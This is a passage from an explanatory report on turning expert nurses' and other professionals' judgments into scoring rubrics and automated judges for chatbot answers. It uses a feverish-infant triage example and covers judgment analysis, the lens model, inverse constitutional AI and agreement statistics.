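People can lose track of their own earlier opinions too. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote an essay against their own view, believing they had freely chosen to. The students' opinions moved towards the position in the essay, but when the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held the new opinion then as well. A comparison group, whose opinions had not shifted, remembered theirs accurately.

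The clinic nurse now knows that the baby had a blood infection. If the tests had been clear, the nurse might remember the same two minutes as excessive caution and never mention that the baby stayed asleep. The timeline helps the interviewer separate what the nurse knew that night from the later test result, but it doesn't show how much weight the nurse gave to each fact.

If every detail in an expert's story points the same way, the expert may be remembering the case as clearer than it was. The baby's normal temperature and peaceful sleep both seemed reassuring at first, so a nurse who no longer remembers anything reassuring has probably simplified the memory. The same is probably true of a nurse who says "I knew straight away" when the notes from that night list three possible diagnoses.

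### Memorable cases and leading questions

Ericsson and Simon cite Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people make large errors because they assume that events they can easily recall are common and typical. Interviews about past incidents collect these easily recalled events. For example, Hoffman's template for the knowledge audit includes a question about a time when the expert noticed something others missed. A nurse can answer truthfully by describing a correct hunch about a quiet baby, without mentioning twenty other quiet babies who were just asleep.

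The choice of incident can bias a study even when researchers ask about ordinary work. In *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering*, Price, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 31 experts, including doctors, to describe how they had solved a typical problem from their jobs. The experts chose the problems themselves, so they may have favoured those with a clear and successful ending. Price and colleagues focused on which decisions the experts made, because retrospective interviews reveal this more easily than how they made them. Researchers studying how nurses recognise illness need the information that is harder to get.

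If every story ends with the expert being proved right, the interviewer should suspect that the stories are a biased sample. A clinic could list the last 20 young babies who came in with a fever and ask each nurse to discuss one picked at random, as well as a case the nurse chooses. The nurse's own, more memorable case is the better source of unusual cues, but the random one gives some idea of whether those cues also appear in babies who are well.

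Pressing an expert for an explanation can also produce a false one. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy playing a wheel-of-fortune game in which visual patterns signalled whether he would win. He had learnt to predict the result correctly, but said he didn't know how the patterns differed. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a description that did not match the real signals. A nurse who cannot describe the "look of the baby" might also give a wrong description if an interviewer keeps asking for one.

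Interviewers who believe that experts decide by recognition can also bias the answers, because many of their questions assume it. In Hoffman's template, the interviewer tells the participant that experts "see meaningful patterns that novices cannot see" and then asks for an example. The interviewer also asks whether any part of a situation has ever "popped" out at the expert. Most experienced people can think of something that fits, and are unlikely to say that they just followed the guidelines. If researchers then count these answers as evidence of recognition, their finding partly reflects the assumption in their questions. The original firefighter study is somewhat less open to this criticism, since its researchers had expected to hear about choices between options.

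Experts' approval of the finished results doesn't solve the problem, because a decision can be familiar to people who did not make it in the case they described. As support for the validity of their final list of 29 decisions, Price and colleagues report that scientists and engineers who see it commonly recognise everything on it as something they always do.

Specific questions are still useful because they bring out details that people would otherwise omit. Interviewers can ask an open question first and record which cues the nurse mentions unprompted. They can also ask whether the nurse compared two courses of action or followed a rule, showing equal interest in either answer. It is a bad sign if the nurse starts using the interviewer's vocabulary or mentions a cue only after the interviewer suggests it.

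A stronger test is to ask a decoy question, about something that probably had no effect on the decision. Nisbett and Wilson describe a problem-solving experiment by Norman Maier in which some people received a useless hint before the one that helped. All of these people credited the useless hint and denied that the other had played any part. An interviewer could ask the nurse whether the day of the week affected the decision. If the nurse gives a reason why it did, the interviewer should be more cautious about the other prompted answers.

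### Checking an account

Where possible, the interviewer should speak to the expert before anyone knows the outcome. After the nurse rings the hospital, a researcher at the clinic could take two minutes to ask what the nurse noticed and how sure the nurse is. This shortens the delay before the interview and rules out hindsight. It also reduces selection, because nobody knows yet which cases will make good stories. If an early interview is impractical, a note or recorded phone call from the time is the next best source.

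Several experts should then look at the same case separately. If four out of five nurses mention the baby's quietness without prompting, the cue is unlikely to be one nurse's private theory. But their agreement does not prove that quietness influenced them. The shoppers who chose the stockings almost all denied that position had affected their choice, and they were all wrong for the same reason.

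The explanation should also predict judgments that the expert has not yet made. The nurse could write down what judgment the explanation implies for each of several new cases, then judge the full cases a few weeks later without being reminded of the predictions. Another person could also make predictions using only the nurse's explanation. The interviewer can then ask the nurse about the cases where the predictions were wrong.

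In an experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss, people learnt to sort items into a category and wrote down their rule, usually in about eight words. A week later they sorted the items again from the written rule, and so did strangers. The learners' new sorting was closer to the strangers' than to their own original sorting, so something they had not written down had guided them the first time. All the sortings were fairly similar, however, so the written rules had captured most of what guided the learners.

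The most direct check is to remove or alter a cue the expert claims to have used and see whether the judgment changes, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the crib passage.

### Changing only the baby's age

Suppose a nurse fails the chatbot's answer about the ten-week-old and gives the baby's age as the main reason. The researcher makes a second copy of the exchange in which the child is two years old. The temperature is still 38.2 °C, the parent still writes "unusually quiet", and the chatbot still advises watching the child for a day. The original answer recommends "frequent feeds", and a nurse might mark it down for that odd wording when the child is two, so the researcher changes the phrase to "frequent drinks" in both copies.

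Before the test, the nurse predicts that the ten-week-old will need urgent assessment and that the decision for a two-year-old will depend on the child's behavior. The researcher then asks other nurses how soon someone should examine the child. A pass or fail would be too crude, because a nurse might fail both answers but find one much more alarming.

Each nurse should see only one version, because a nurse who saw both would notice what had changed and could give the textbook answers. The researcher assigns 40 nurses at random, 20 to each age. If 19 of the 20 want the ten-week-old seen urgently, but only 6 of the other 20 want this for the two-year-old, age has changed the judgment, as the nurse said it would.

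If the numbers are 19 and 18, age made little difference in this case. Nurses may still consider age in other cases, since the words "unusually quiet" might be enough to make them want either child seen urgently. Repeating the comparison with the same messages, except that the parent describes the child as behaving normally, would help to show whether they ignore age.

These results describe nurses as a group. To test the nurse who gave the explanation, the researcher could write two versions of each of ten fever messages, changing only the patient's age, and show them to the nurse over several weeks, mixed with unrelated cases. A single pair would be weak evidence because the nurse might judge the same message differently from one week to the next.

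Testing more ages would show how the nurses use the cue. If they treat three months as a strict limit, the urgency they assign should fall sharply between 12 and 14 weeks. If it falls gradually, they are probably treating age as one consideration among several, even if they quote the limit when asked.

Age also affects what the other details mean. A quiet two-year-old may have stopped playing and talking, while a quiet ten-week-old may just seem to be sleeping well. The test cannot show whether age influenced the nurses directly or by changing how they interpreted "unusually quiet".

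The test also can't show whether the nurses are right. Medical evidence supports the age limit, but the clinic nurse's cue about undressing is based only on the story of one baby. If a researcher changed "he stayed asleep" to "he screamed" in a written case, every nurse might become less worried. As with the signs of bowel disease, only records of what happened to such babies could show whether the nurses should be less worried.

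## Inferring experts' cues from their decisions

Changing the baby's age tests a single cue that a nurse has already named. A researcher can also collect dozens of a nurse's decisions on cases where several cues vary, then use statistics to work out which cues the nurse uses and how much weight each one gets. Psychologists call this judgment analysis, or policy capturing. The nurse doesn't have to explain the decisions, so the method avoids explanations that are misremembered or invented.

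### Judgment analysis step by step

The researcher starts by listing the cues that might matter. For parents' messages about sick children, the list might be whether the child is under three months old, has a temperature of 38 °C or more, seems unusually quiet, and is feeding badly. The researcher scores each of these cues 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not.

The researcher then finds or writes cases in which the cues vary. If every quiet baby in the set also feeds badly, the analysis can't separate the effects of the two cues. Varying the cues independently avoids this but can produce combinations that a nurse would never see in practice. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) suggests that a researcher may need as many as 15 to 20 cases per cue before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. At that ratio, four cues would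 need 60 to 80 messages, which a nurse could rate in an hour or so at one minute each.

The nurse rates how urgently someone should see each child, from 0 to 100, and the researcher fits a regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings:

judgment = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + error

Each X is a cue and each b is its weight. In an invented result, every child starts at 15 points. Being under three months adds 35, a fever adds 20, unusual quietness adds 20 and poor feeding adds 5. For an unusually quiet ten-week-old who has a fever but is feeding normally, the model's score is 15 + 35 + 20 + 20 = 90. If the nurse gave that message 97, the error is 7.

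The weights are easy to compare here because all the cues use the same 0-to-1 scale. If the researcher had entered age in weeks and temperature in degrees, they would have to convert the cues to a common scale before comparing the weights. The researcher should also test the model on messages that weren't used to fit it, since a regression with many cues and few cases can fit noise.

A plain regression adds the same 20 points for quietness whatever the child's age. The nurse at the walk-in clinic interpreted quietness differently depending on the child's age and fever. A researcher can add a term for that combination, but only after suspecting that it matters.

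### The lens model

Judgment analysis describes how the nurse judges, whether or not the nurse is right. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model brings in the outcome as well. The cues sit in the middle, like a lens, with the nurse's judgment on one side and the child's true condition on the other. The researcher fits two regressions to the same cues, one predicting the nurse's judgments and the other predicting how ill the children turned out to be. An equation that Tucker published in 1964 connects the two:

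r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Every term is a correlation.

| Term | What it measures | In the fever example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Correlation between the judgments and the outcomes | How accurate the nurse is |
| Re | Correlation between the outcomes and their best linear prediction from the cues | How well the listed cues predict illness |
| Rs | Correlation between the judgments and their best linear prediction from the cues | How closely the nurse keeps to one fixed weighting of the listed cues |
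| G | Correlation between the two sets of predictions | How well the nurse's weighting matches the one that predicts illness |
| C | Correlation between the errors of the two regressions | Whether the nurse tends to be right when departing from that weighting |

Suppose that G is 0.9, Re and Rs are both 0.8, and C is 0. The second half of the equation is then zero, so the nurse's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.576. A regression model of the nurse's judgments applies the nurse's weights the same way every time, so replacing the nurse with the model raises Rs to 1 and accuracy to G × Re, or 0.72. The model is more accurate than the nurse, even though it contains only the nurse's own policy.

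If C is 0.5 instead, the second half of the equation adds 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.18. The nurse now scores 0.756, while the model still scores 0.72. With these values of G, Re and Rs, the nurse beats the model whenever C exceeds 0.4.

C rises above zero when the nurse uses a valid cue that is missing from the list. The clinic nurse saw a baby stay asleep while being undressed, and would have rated him as more urgent than his age and temperature alone implied. If such babies are ill more often than other babies with the same listed cues, the nurse's departures from the model partly reflect skill. C can also be positive because the nurse combines the listed cues in a way that simple addition misses, and in both cases the model leaves out part of the nurse's skill.

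A researcher needs outcomes to calculate Re, G and C. A developer who has only a nurse's ratings of chatbot answers can calculate the weights and Rs but cannot tell whether the part of the nurse's judgment that the weights don't explain is noise or expertise.

### Models that outperform the people they imitate

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested whether models of experts are more accurate than the experts themselves. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a model to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' diagnoses, then compared the psychologist's ratings and the model's predictions with those diagnoses.

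The typical psychologist's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's at 0.31. 86 per cent of the models did better than the psychologist they were modelled on. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the other nine-tenths, 72 per cent still did better.

The lens equation explains the result. On average, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was only 0.08. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologists lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from whatever skill C represents. The task was also hard, since even the best linear formula fitted directly to the diagnoses reached an accuracy of only 0.46.

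Averaging the psychologists' ratings worked better than modelling them. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of that mean scored slightly lower, at 0.33, probably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. If several nurses rate every chatbot answer, a linear model of their average may not be more accurate than the average itself, but it would save them from having to rate every new answer.

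Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested whether the models outperform the experts because they capture the experts' weights. They built models with random weights, keeping only the direction of each cue, so that a better test score always counted in a student's favour. The table gives the correlations with the true outcomes in the five sets of judgments that Dawes reports.

| What people judged | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
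|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later staff ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better in every row. Two weighted sums of the same cues usually rank cases in much the same order if each cue counts in the right direction. For example, if X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. In the ellipse study, the true values depended only on combinations of features, because the experimenters multiplied pairs of features and added the results. Adding up the features with equal weights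 still came very close to those values. A linear model of the nurse may therefore approximate the effect of combining fever and quietness better than one would expect, as long as quietness never makes a child *less* worrying.

Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing "what to look for" and bad at combining the information. One example he describes is Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded the features they saw, and rated the overall severity of the disease. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did. Imitating the doctors' ratings with a model would not have helped. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, put the gain from doing so at −0.01.

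These results suggest that finding the right criteria for a rubric matters more than fine-tuning the points. But a correlation over many cases barely reflects rare disasters. With equal weights, a warm tone, clear wording and accurate advice about fluids could outweigh a dangerous suggestion to wait a day. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) also point out in *Determinants of linear judgment* that the standard lens equation treats errors in both directions alike. Missing a sick baby, however, is far worse than sending a healthy one to a clinic.

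### How much skill the models miss

Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 259 tasks from 78 papers covering five decades (the version published in 2008 has 249). Judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and the accuracy of models of the judges averaged 0.64. C averaged 0.05, so in most of these tasks the judges had little useful knowledge that the models didn't capture.

In many of the tasks, students in a laboratory looked at two or three numbers supplied by an experimenter, which left little room for such knowledge. C was 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices. It was also higher when people had to find or interpret the cues themselves (0.13) than when the experimenter supplied them (0.03). In tasks with more than three cues, people who worked out the cues themselves were more accurate than those who were given them (0.62 versus 0.46). Karelaia and Hogarth infer that the more accurate group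 used information the researchers had left out of the model.

These differences are suggestive, but the tasks differed in other ways too, and experts were no more accurate than novices overall. An average C of 0.17 is also well below the 0.4 the nurse needed in the worked example. The typical expert in these studies had some knowledge that the model did not capture, but not enough to make up for being inconsistent.

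Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies in which people received feedback as they went along, and found a smaller advantage for the models. Across 52 tasks, replacing judges with their models raised accuracy by an average of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. Correcting for measurement error in a subset of the studies raised the overall gain to 0.23, so the uncorrected figures may understate what models can do. On the uncorrected figures, a developer who replaced experienced nurses with a linear model of their judgments should expect to save time but not necessarily improve accuracy.

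The result can also depend on details of the analysis. Dawes describes a study by Robert Libby in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74 per cent of the firms and models of their judgments about 72 per cent, which looked like a rare case of experts outperforming their models. Goldberg noticed that several of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, so he rescaled them and refitted the models. After this change, 72 per cent of the models were more accurate than the officers they imitated. How a researcher turns a cue into a number can therefore determine whether the expert or the model is more accurate, and a phrase like "unusually quiet" is harder to quantify than a financial ratio.

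### Stated weights and fitted weights

Researchers can also use judgment analysis to check how well experts know their own policies. After rating the messages, the nurse divides 100 points among the four cues according to how much each one mattered, and the researcher compares the points with the fitted weights. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed such studies in 1971 and found serious mismatches, with people giving too many points to minor cues and too few to the handful that drove most of their judgments. A nurse might give feeding 25 points because a good nurse ought to ask about it, even though the regression shows that it hardly affected the ratings.

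Reilly and Doherty later argued that this test is too hard. Few people have practice at expressing what they care about as a set of percentages, and someone may know their own policy without being able to produce the numbers. They showed people several sets of fitted weights, including their own, and found that many could pick out theirs. A fever project could try this with five nurses by showing each of them all five sets of weights without names. A nurse who guessed would have a one in five chance of being right.

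The fitted weights are also an imperfect standard for judging the nurse's account. When two cues usually appear together, a regression may give most of the weight to one of them largely by chance. Klein and MacGregor warn that a regression can predict an expert's judgments well even if its weights don't correspond to anything in the expert's thinking. They still consider it valuable for corroborating findings from other methods, including more intrusive ones. If the nurse says in an interview that age matters most, and age has by far the largest weight across 80 messages, the two results support each other because the methods have different weaknesses.

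### Extracting criteria from preference data

A reward model is also a model of the judges whose decisions it is trained on. It takes the text of an answer as input, so nobody has to list the cues beforehand, but people can't tell from its weights which cues it uses. Several recent systems try to recover readable criteria from the same kind of data.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) runs Constitutional AI in reverse. It starts with pairs of answers in which a person has chosen the better one, and works back to a list of principles, or constitution. A language model looks at each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. The program groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the program counts how often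 the result matches the person's choice. The principles with the highest number of matches minus mismatches become the constitution.

To test a constitution, Findeis and colleagues gave it to a language model and asked the model to choose the better answer in pairs it had not seen. On ordinary human preferences the constitution made little difference, because the model already shared most of them. They therefore reversed all the human choices. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed choices. With a constitution extracted from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66 per cent. An older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did no better than chance with the same constitutions. The method can pick up a standard that differs from the model's own, but even with the constitution GPT-4o disagreed with about a third of the reversed choices, where guessing would disagree with half.

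The method can also reveal standards nobody meant to set. In one large collection of chatbot comparisons, choosing the "overly lengthy" answer matched people's preferences 57 per cent of the time. If applied to the choices of the lay raters who liked the kind reply about the ten-week-old, the method might well produce a principle such as "choose the more reassuring answer", from which a developer would see the problem.

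Findeis and colleagues state that a principle can match people's choices without having caused them, and that several different constitutions may fit the same data equally well. Fitted weights have the same weakness. By default, the researchers' program also discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs, which would cause a more specific problem for a medical project. Very few conversations with a general chatbot concern a feverish baby under three months, so the program would drop the criterion that matters most in that case. A developer could lower the threshold or analyse the fever conversations separately, but would first need to know that fever in babies deserved special treatment.

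Two newer systems find criteria in different ways. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used both in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a study of human preferences in fields from mathematics to humour. One of them, AutoMetrics, gives a language model a set of texts with their labels, such as accepted or rejected, and prompts it to propose measures that would predict the labels. Spangher and colleagues extended AutoMetrics by repeatedly showing the model the examples it had got wrong and prompting it for more measures.

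HypotheSAEs first trains a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that represents each text with a small number of active features, and keeps the features that best predict the labels. A language model then generates a description of what the texts that activate each feature have in common. HypotheSAEs can therefore detect a pattern before anyone has named it, which neither a regression on listed cues nor inverse constitutional AI can do. But the language model's description is a guess. A feature might respond to something real in worrying messages about babies, and the model might wrongly describe it as "anxious tone".

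Spangher and colleagues pooled the criteria from these and two other methods, and tried to remove any that predicted preferences for irrelevant reasons, such as the time of day when someone posted a text. They turned each remaining criterion into a program or an instruction for an automated judge, and used a regression to select the most useful ones. For proposed changes to software, the criteria included the number of tests that failed before the change and passed after it. The procedure is essentially judgment analysis with a machine listing the cues. The selected criteria captured much of what people preferred, but in every field a model trained directly on the texts and preferences predicted those preferences better.

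### Using interviews and decisions together

A regression can weigh only the cues that someone has listed, but interviews can add others, such as the mother's cheerful remark that the clinic nurse mentioned. For tasks with known outcomes, Goldberg similarly proposed that people discover new cues and better ways of combining them, while a formula makes the predictions.

The nurse's decisions can in turn improve the interviews, because the interviewer can ask about the messages where the model's errors were largest. Suppose the nurse rates 80 messages and the model predicts 74 of the ratings to within ten points. In the other six, the nurse was much more worried than the model predicted. The interviewer can show the nurse those six messages and ask what stood out, without mentioning the model. If the nurse points out that in four of them a parent described the change in the baby as good news,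 the researcher can add that as a fifth cue and collect ratings on a new set of messages. The cue belongs in the model if it improves the predictions for the new set. Otherwise, the nurse's explanation may have been a plausible story about six ratings that differed from the model's predictions by chance.

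## From interview transcripts to scoring standards and an automated judge

Once a project has interviewed its nurses and checked their accounts, it still has only transcripts, and an automated judge can do little with a remark like "he stayed asleep". Someone has to turn the remark into a criterion that specifies when it applies and what a good answer would do in that case. Surgeons use a careful procedure to develop such criteria for assessing trainees. In AI, the fullest example is a study by Forum AI, which builds judges from expert interviews.

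### Coding the transcript

The transcript of a two-hour interview often fills 20 to 30 pages, and the same two minutes of the story may come up in several places because the interviewer went over them more than once. Harenčárová's *Structured Analysis of Critical Decision Method Data* (2015) uses one of nine interviews with paramedics to show how to reconstruct the story. The analyst charts the information, decisions and actions in the order they happened and writes a short summary of how they connect. The analyst then makes a table with a row for each decision and columns for the cues, how the expert interpreted them, what the expert did, why, and with what goal. In the example, an ambulance crew hears that an elderly man is choking and turning blue. They take the resuscitation kit and leave the stretcher behind because it would slow them down and they want to reach him quickly.

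For the nurse at the walk-in clinic, the cue would be that a nine-week-old who had a fever that morning stayed asleep while being undressed, and the decision would be to call the hospital. The analyst might write "too drowsy for his age" in the column for meaning, but should mark it as an inference because the nurse never said it. Several cells in Harenčárová's table are blank, and such blanks are worth keeping because the interviewer can use them to decide what to ask next time.

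Sometimes one term covers several observations. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) describes 14 interviews with hospital doctors about children with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. For each of the 23 incidents, at least two analysts independently listed the cues and then agreed on a final list. They noticed that doctors judged capillary refill (how fast colour returns to skin after someone presses it) in different ways, so they made a separate inventory of the cues involved. The phrase "wasn't right" needs the same kind of inventory. The analyst would go through every interview in which a nurse used it and list what the nurse had been looking at.

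A language model could do some of this work. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators rated the labels that models gave to interview passages, and most ratings were "good". The models did well at explaining why they had picked a passage (42.7 per cent of ratings were "excellent") and worst at balancing what people literally said with what they meant (13.5 per cent were "poor"). A model could probably find every remark about sleep in ten transcripts, but a person should still decide whether a mother's remark that her baby had been "very good all day" was a warning sign.

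### Merging the experts' accounts

Different nurses will mention different cues, and someone has to combine them while keeping track of who said what. Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2021), in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, drew a separate diagram for each of six intelligence analysts, had each analyst check their own, and then overlaid the diagrams. Every theme in the combined diagram can be traced to a named diagram and a moment in the recording. With the same links, if a nurse later objects to a criterion, the team can look up the words it came from. However, one researcher did all the coding, so another might have found different themes.

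*Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* (Campioni-Norman, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure, agreed between a European and an American surgical society, that adds a vote to expert interviews. Researchers interview surgeons, typically more than 15, about each step of an operation and the errors they have seen. They turn the results into statements, and the surgeons individually rate each one as mandatory, optional or prohibited. The surgeons then see the group's ratings and comments and vote again until enough of them agree, usually 70 per cent, or they reach a set number of rounds. This voting method, called a Delphi process, can include many more people than interviews can. For a urology course, *Development of the European Laparoscopic Intermediate Urological Skills LUSs2 Curriculum* reports two rounds with an average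 of 61 experts.

The three labels suit chatbot answers well. For the feverish ten-week-old, nurses would presumably rate "tell the parent to get the baby examined urgently" as mandatory and "suggest waiting a day" as prohibited. But a vote can remove the knowledge the interviews were meant to find. If only one nurse in ten has noticed that parents describe a worrying quietness as good behaviour, the other nine may rate the statement as optional because they have never thought about it. The team could test such a cue on cases instead of deciding by vote.

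Few medical projects have taken this step formally. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, counted 73 studies that used interviews but only two that used consensus exercises. In four studies, someone reviewed the procedures written from the interviews.

### Four criteria for the baby with a fever

Before writing any criteria, the team should read the official guidance. NICE, which publishes clinical guidelines for England, puts feverish babies as young as the ten-week-old in its high-risk group. Under its guidance, a professional who assesses such a baby remotely should arrange an in-person examination within two hours, or send for emergency help if the illness looks immediately life-threatening. The guidance also includes two of the clinic nurse's points, that difficulty waking is a warning sign and that clinicians should not rely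 on a fall in temperature after medicine.

So only a team that had skipped the guidance would have needed the interview to learn that those two points matter. The interview's clearest addition is the mother who reported a warning sign as good news. The table combines the guidance, the interview and the nurse's objection to the chatbot's soothing answer.

| Criterion | When it applies | Pass | Fail |
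|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent referral | The baby is under three months old and has had a temperature of 38 °C or more at any point in this illness | "Someone needs to examine your baby in person within two hours." | "Watch your baby for a day and call a doctor if the fever persists." |
| Feeding and alertness | A child has a fever and the parent hasn't said how the child is feeding and waking | Gives any urgent advice first, then asks whether the child wakes easily and feeds normally | Asks nothing, or holds back urgent advice until the parent replies |
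| Comfort advice | The answer suggests ways to keep the child comfortable | "Keep offering feeds, and don't wrap your baby up too warmly." | "Sponge your baby with lukewarm water to bring the fever down." |
| Clear tone | The parent needs to do something soon | Puts the action in the first two sentences, calmly and in plain words | Opens with reassurance that makes the action sound optional |

The words "at any point in this illness" come from the clinic case. A draft worded "has a temperature of 38 °C or more" would not have applied to the nine-week-old, whose temperature was 37.4 °C by the time the nurse saw him, so an answer that sent him home would have passed. The criterion on alertness also needs a note that "She's been an angel, hardly a peep" should not count as a description of how a baby is waking, so a good answer would still include a question about this.

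The chatbot's original answer passes the comfort standard, because frequent feeds are good advice, but fails the other three. Improving its tone and adding the missing questions would raise its score to three out of four, even though it would still advise waiting. Referral alone must therefore decide the result whenever it applies, regardless of how the developer later combines the scores for training.

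*KWBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models notice unstated problems in office work, has a useful check for this. Its designers list the errors they expect before they write the rubric. If an answer with those errors would still pass every mandatory criterion, the rubric is too easy. The nurses' descriptions of what a beginner would do can supply the errors. For example, a test answer based on the junior colleague's view that the temperature was down and the baby had settled would have exposed the faulty first draft.

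### Testing the criteria on new raters

The people who wrote a criterion know what they meant by it, so other people should test whether it is clear. Campioni-Norman and colleagues hold a workshop for five to seven people, including surgeons who took no part in the earlier stages. The participants score videos while thinking aloud, and the team rewrites any criterion that different participants interpret differently.

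For the fever criteria, new nurses might disagree about an answer that says "take your baby to be seen if you're worried". One might pass it because it mentions being seen, while another fails it because a parent who thinks the baby is sleeping well won't worry. The team could add that sentence to the criterion as an example of a fail, then test the new wording on nurses who haven't heard the discussion. Vaccination would be harder to settle. NICE notes that some vaccines cause fever in babies under three months, and many babies have their first ones at about two months. The nurses would have to decide whether an answer may mention this, and whether it may ever soften the advice to have the baby examined.

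The test cases should include some where a criterion doesn't apply. In the sepsis project, the team turned the interviews into simulated patients for training doctors, and added a child with a heart rhythm problem so that the answer would not always be sepsis. A chatbot that sends every feverish child to hospital would always pass the referral criterion. Messages about cheerful two-year-olds with a fever would show that it refers too often, as long as the standard also penalises needless referrals.

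A standard should also separate good work from bad. Eighteen doctors each tried three of the simulated sepsis cases, and they recognised sepsis in 19 of the 54 attempts. The odds of recognising it were 2.6 times as high for experienced doctors as for novices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the result is compatible with no difference.

Raters who have learnt a standard can still gradually start applying it differently. Campioni-Norman and colleagues recommend training them on videos with agreed scores and checking regularly how well they agree with each other. They estimate that the stages from the first literature review to the end of the workshop take about 16 to 20 months. An AI developer is unlikely to wait that long, but much of the time goes on recruiting surgeons and running surveys, which a smaller project could shorten.

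### The Forum AI study

Goldfarb and colleagues followed a similar sequence to build judges of how chatbots handle news. They adapted CTA by showing senior experts the same AI answers and asking about the cues, comparisons and hypothetical changes behind their verdicts. The interviews covered several subject areas and took several hundred hours. Experts from different professions tended to evaluate answers in a similar order. They first decided what kind of answer the question called for, then looked at how the chatbot had handled the question's assumptions, checked for field-specific signs of quality, and judged the answer as a whole.

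A small internal group turned the transcripts into draft standards and revised them against examples. A mostly different set of experts then labelled answers to make a gold set, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. When raters kept disagreeing about the same standard, the team treated this as a sign of a bad definition and rewrote it. Once the labelling rules were final, the team adjusted only the judge, so that nobody could improve its score by redefining the right answer.

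Under the standard for sources, the judge sorts each source that a chatbot cites into one of six types: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. It also flags outlets under state control, such as Russia's RT, but not state-funded broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC. A formula from the expert panel turns these labels into a score out of 100.

Neutrality was harder to define, and the experts settled on a flowchart that starts with the type of question. If a user asks for the case for a policy, a one-sided answer is neutral because the user requested it, and a refusal is a failure. If a user asks whether the government should adopt the policy, the answer has to present both sides without steering the user toward either. Each rule comes with examples that pass and examples that fail. The fever criteria have a similar structure, since advice to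 wait can be fine for a two-year-old but dangerous for a ten-week-old.

The team used language models only for steps that need judgment and ordinary code for the rest. In a judge for fever advice, a model could extract the child's age and highest temperature from the parent's message, and code could check whether the child is under three months old with a temperature of 38 °C or more. A model would then decide whether the answer really told the parent to get the child examined. Separating the steps makes it easier for a developer to tell whether the judge misread the age or misjudged the advice.

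### Measuring agreement

Two experts who had not helped write the standards labelled a test set for each one, with about 150 sources and 160 answers. Goldfarb and colleagues report their agreement as Krippendorff's α, which compares how often raters disagreed with how often they would have disagreed if someone had shuffled their labels at random:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

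As with kappa, an α of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two experts label 100 answers, half of their labels are "neutral", and they disagree on 14 answers. If the labels were shuffled, they would differ about half the time, so α is 1 − (0.14 ÷ 0.5), or 0.72. Goldfarb and colleagues set 0.67 as the minimum.

They compare the judge's labels with the experts' agreed labels using F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the judge's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real problems that the judge catches:

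F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If experts mark 20 fever answers as failing and a judge marks 25, including 18 of the experts' 20, the judge's precision is 18/25 (0.72), its recall is 18/20 (0.90) and its F1 is 0.80. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a judge can't get a high score by failing everything or only the most obvious cases. With several categories, researchers calculate F1 for each and average the scores, which can be weighted equally or in favor of the more common categories.

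| Standard | Experts with each other (α) | Judge with experts (F1, common categories count more) | Judge with experts (F1, categories count equally) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source type | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| State control | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

These are good results for three of the four standards. Experts new to the rules could apply them fairly consistently, and the judge mostly gave the same labels. Political lean, which the raters assessed only for answers that failed on neutrality, fell just short of the minimum. The figure for source type is lower when categories count equally, which suggests that the judge was weaker on some of the rarer types.

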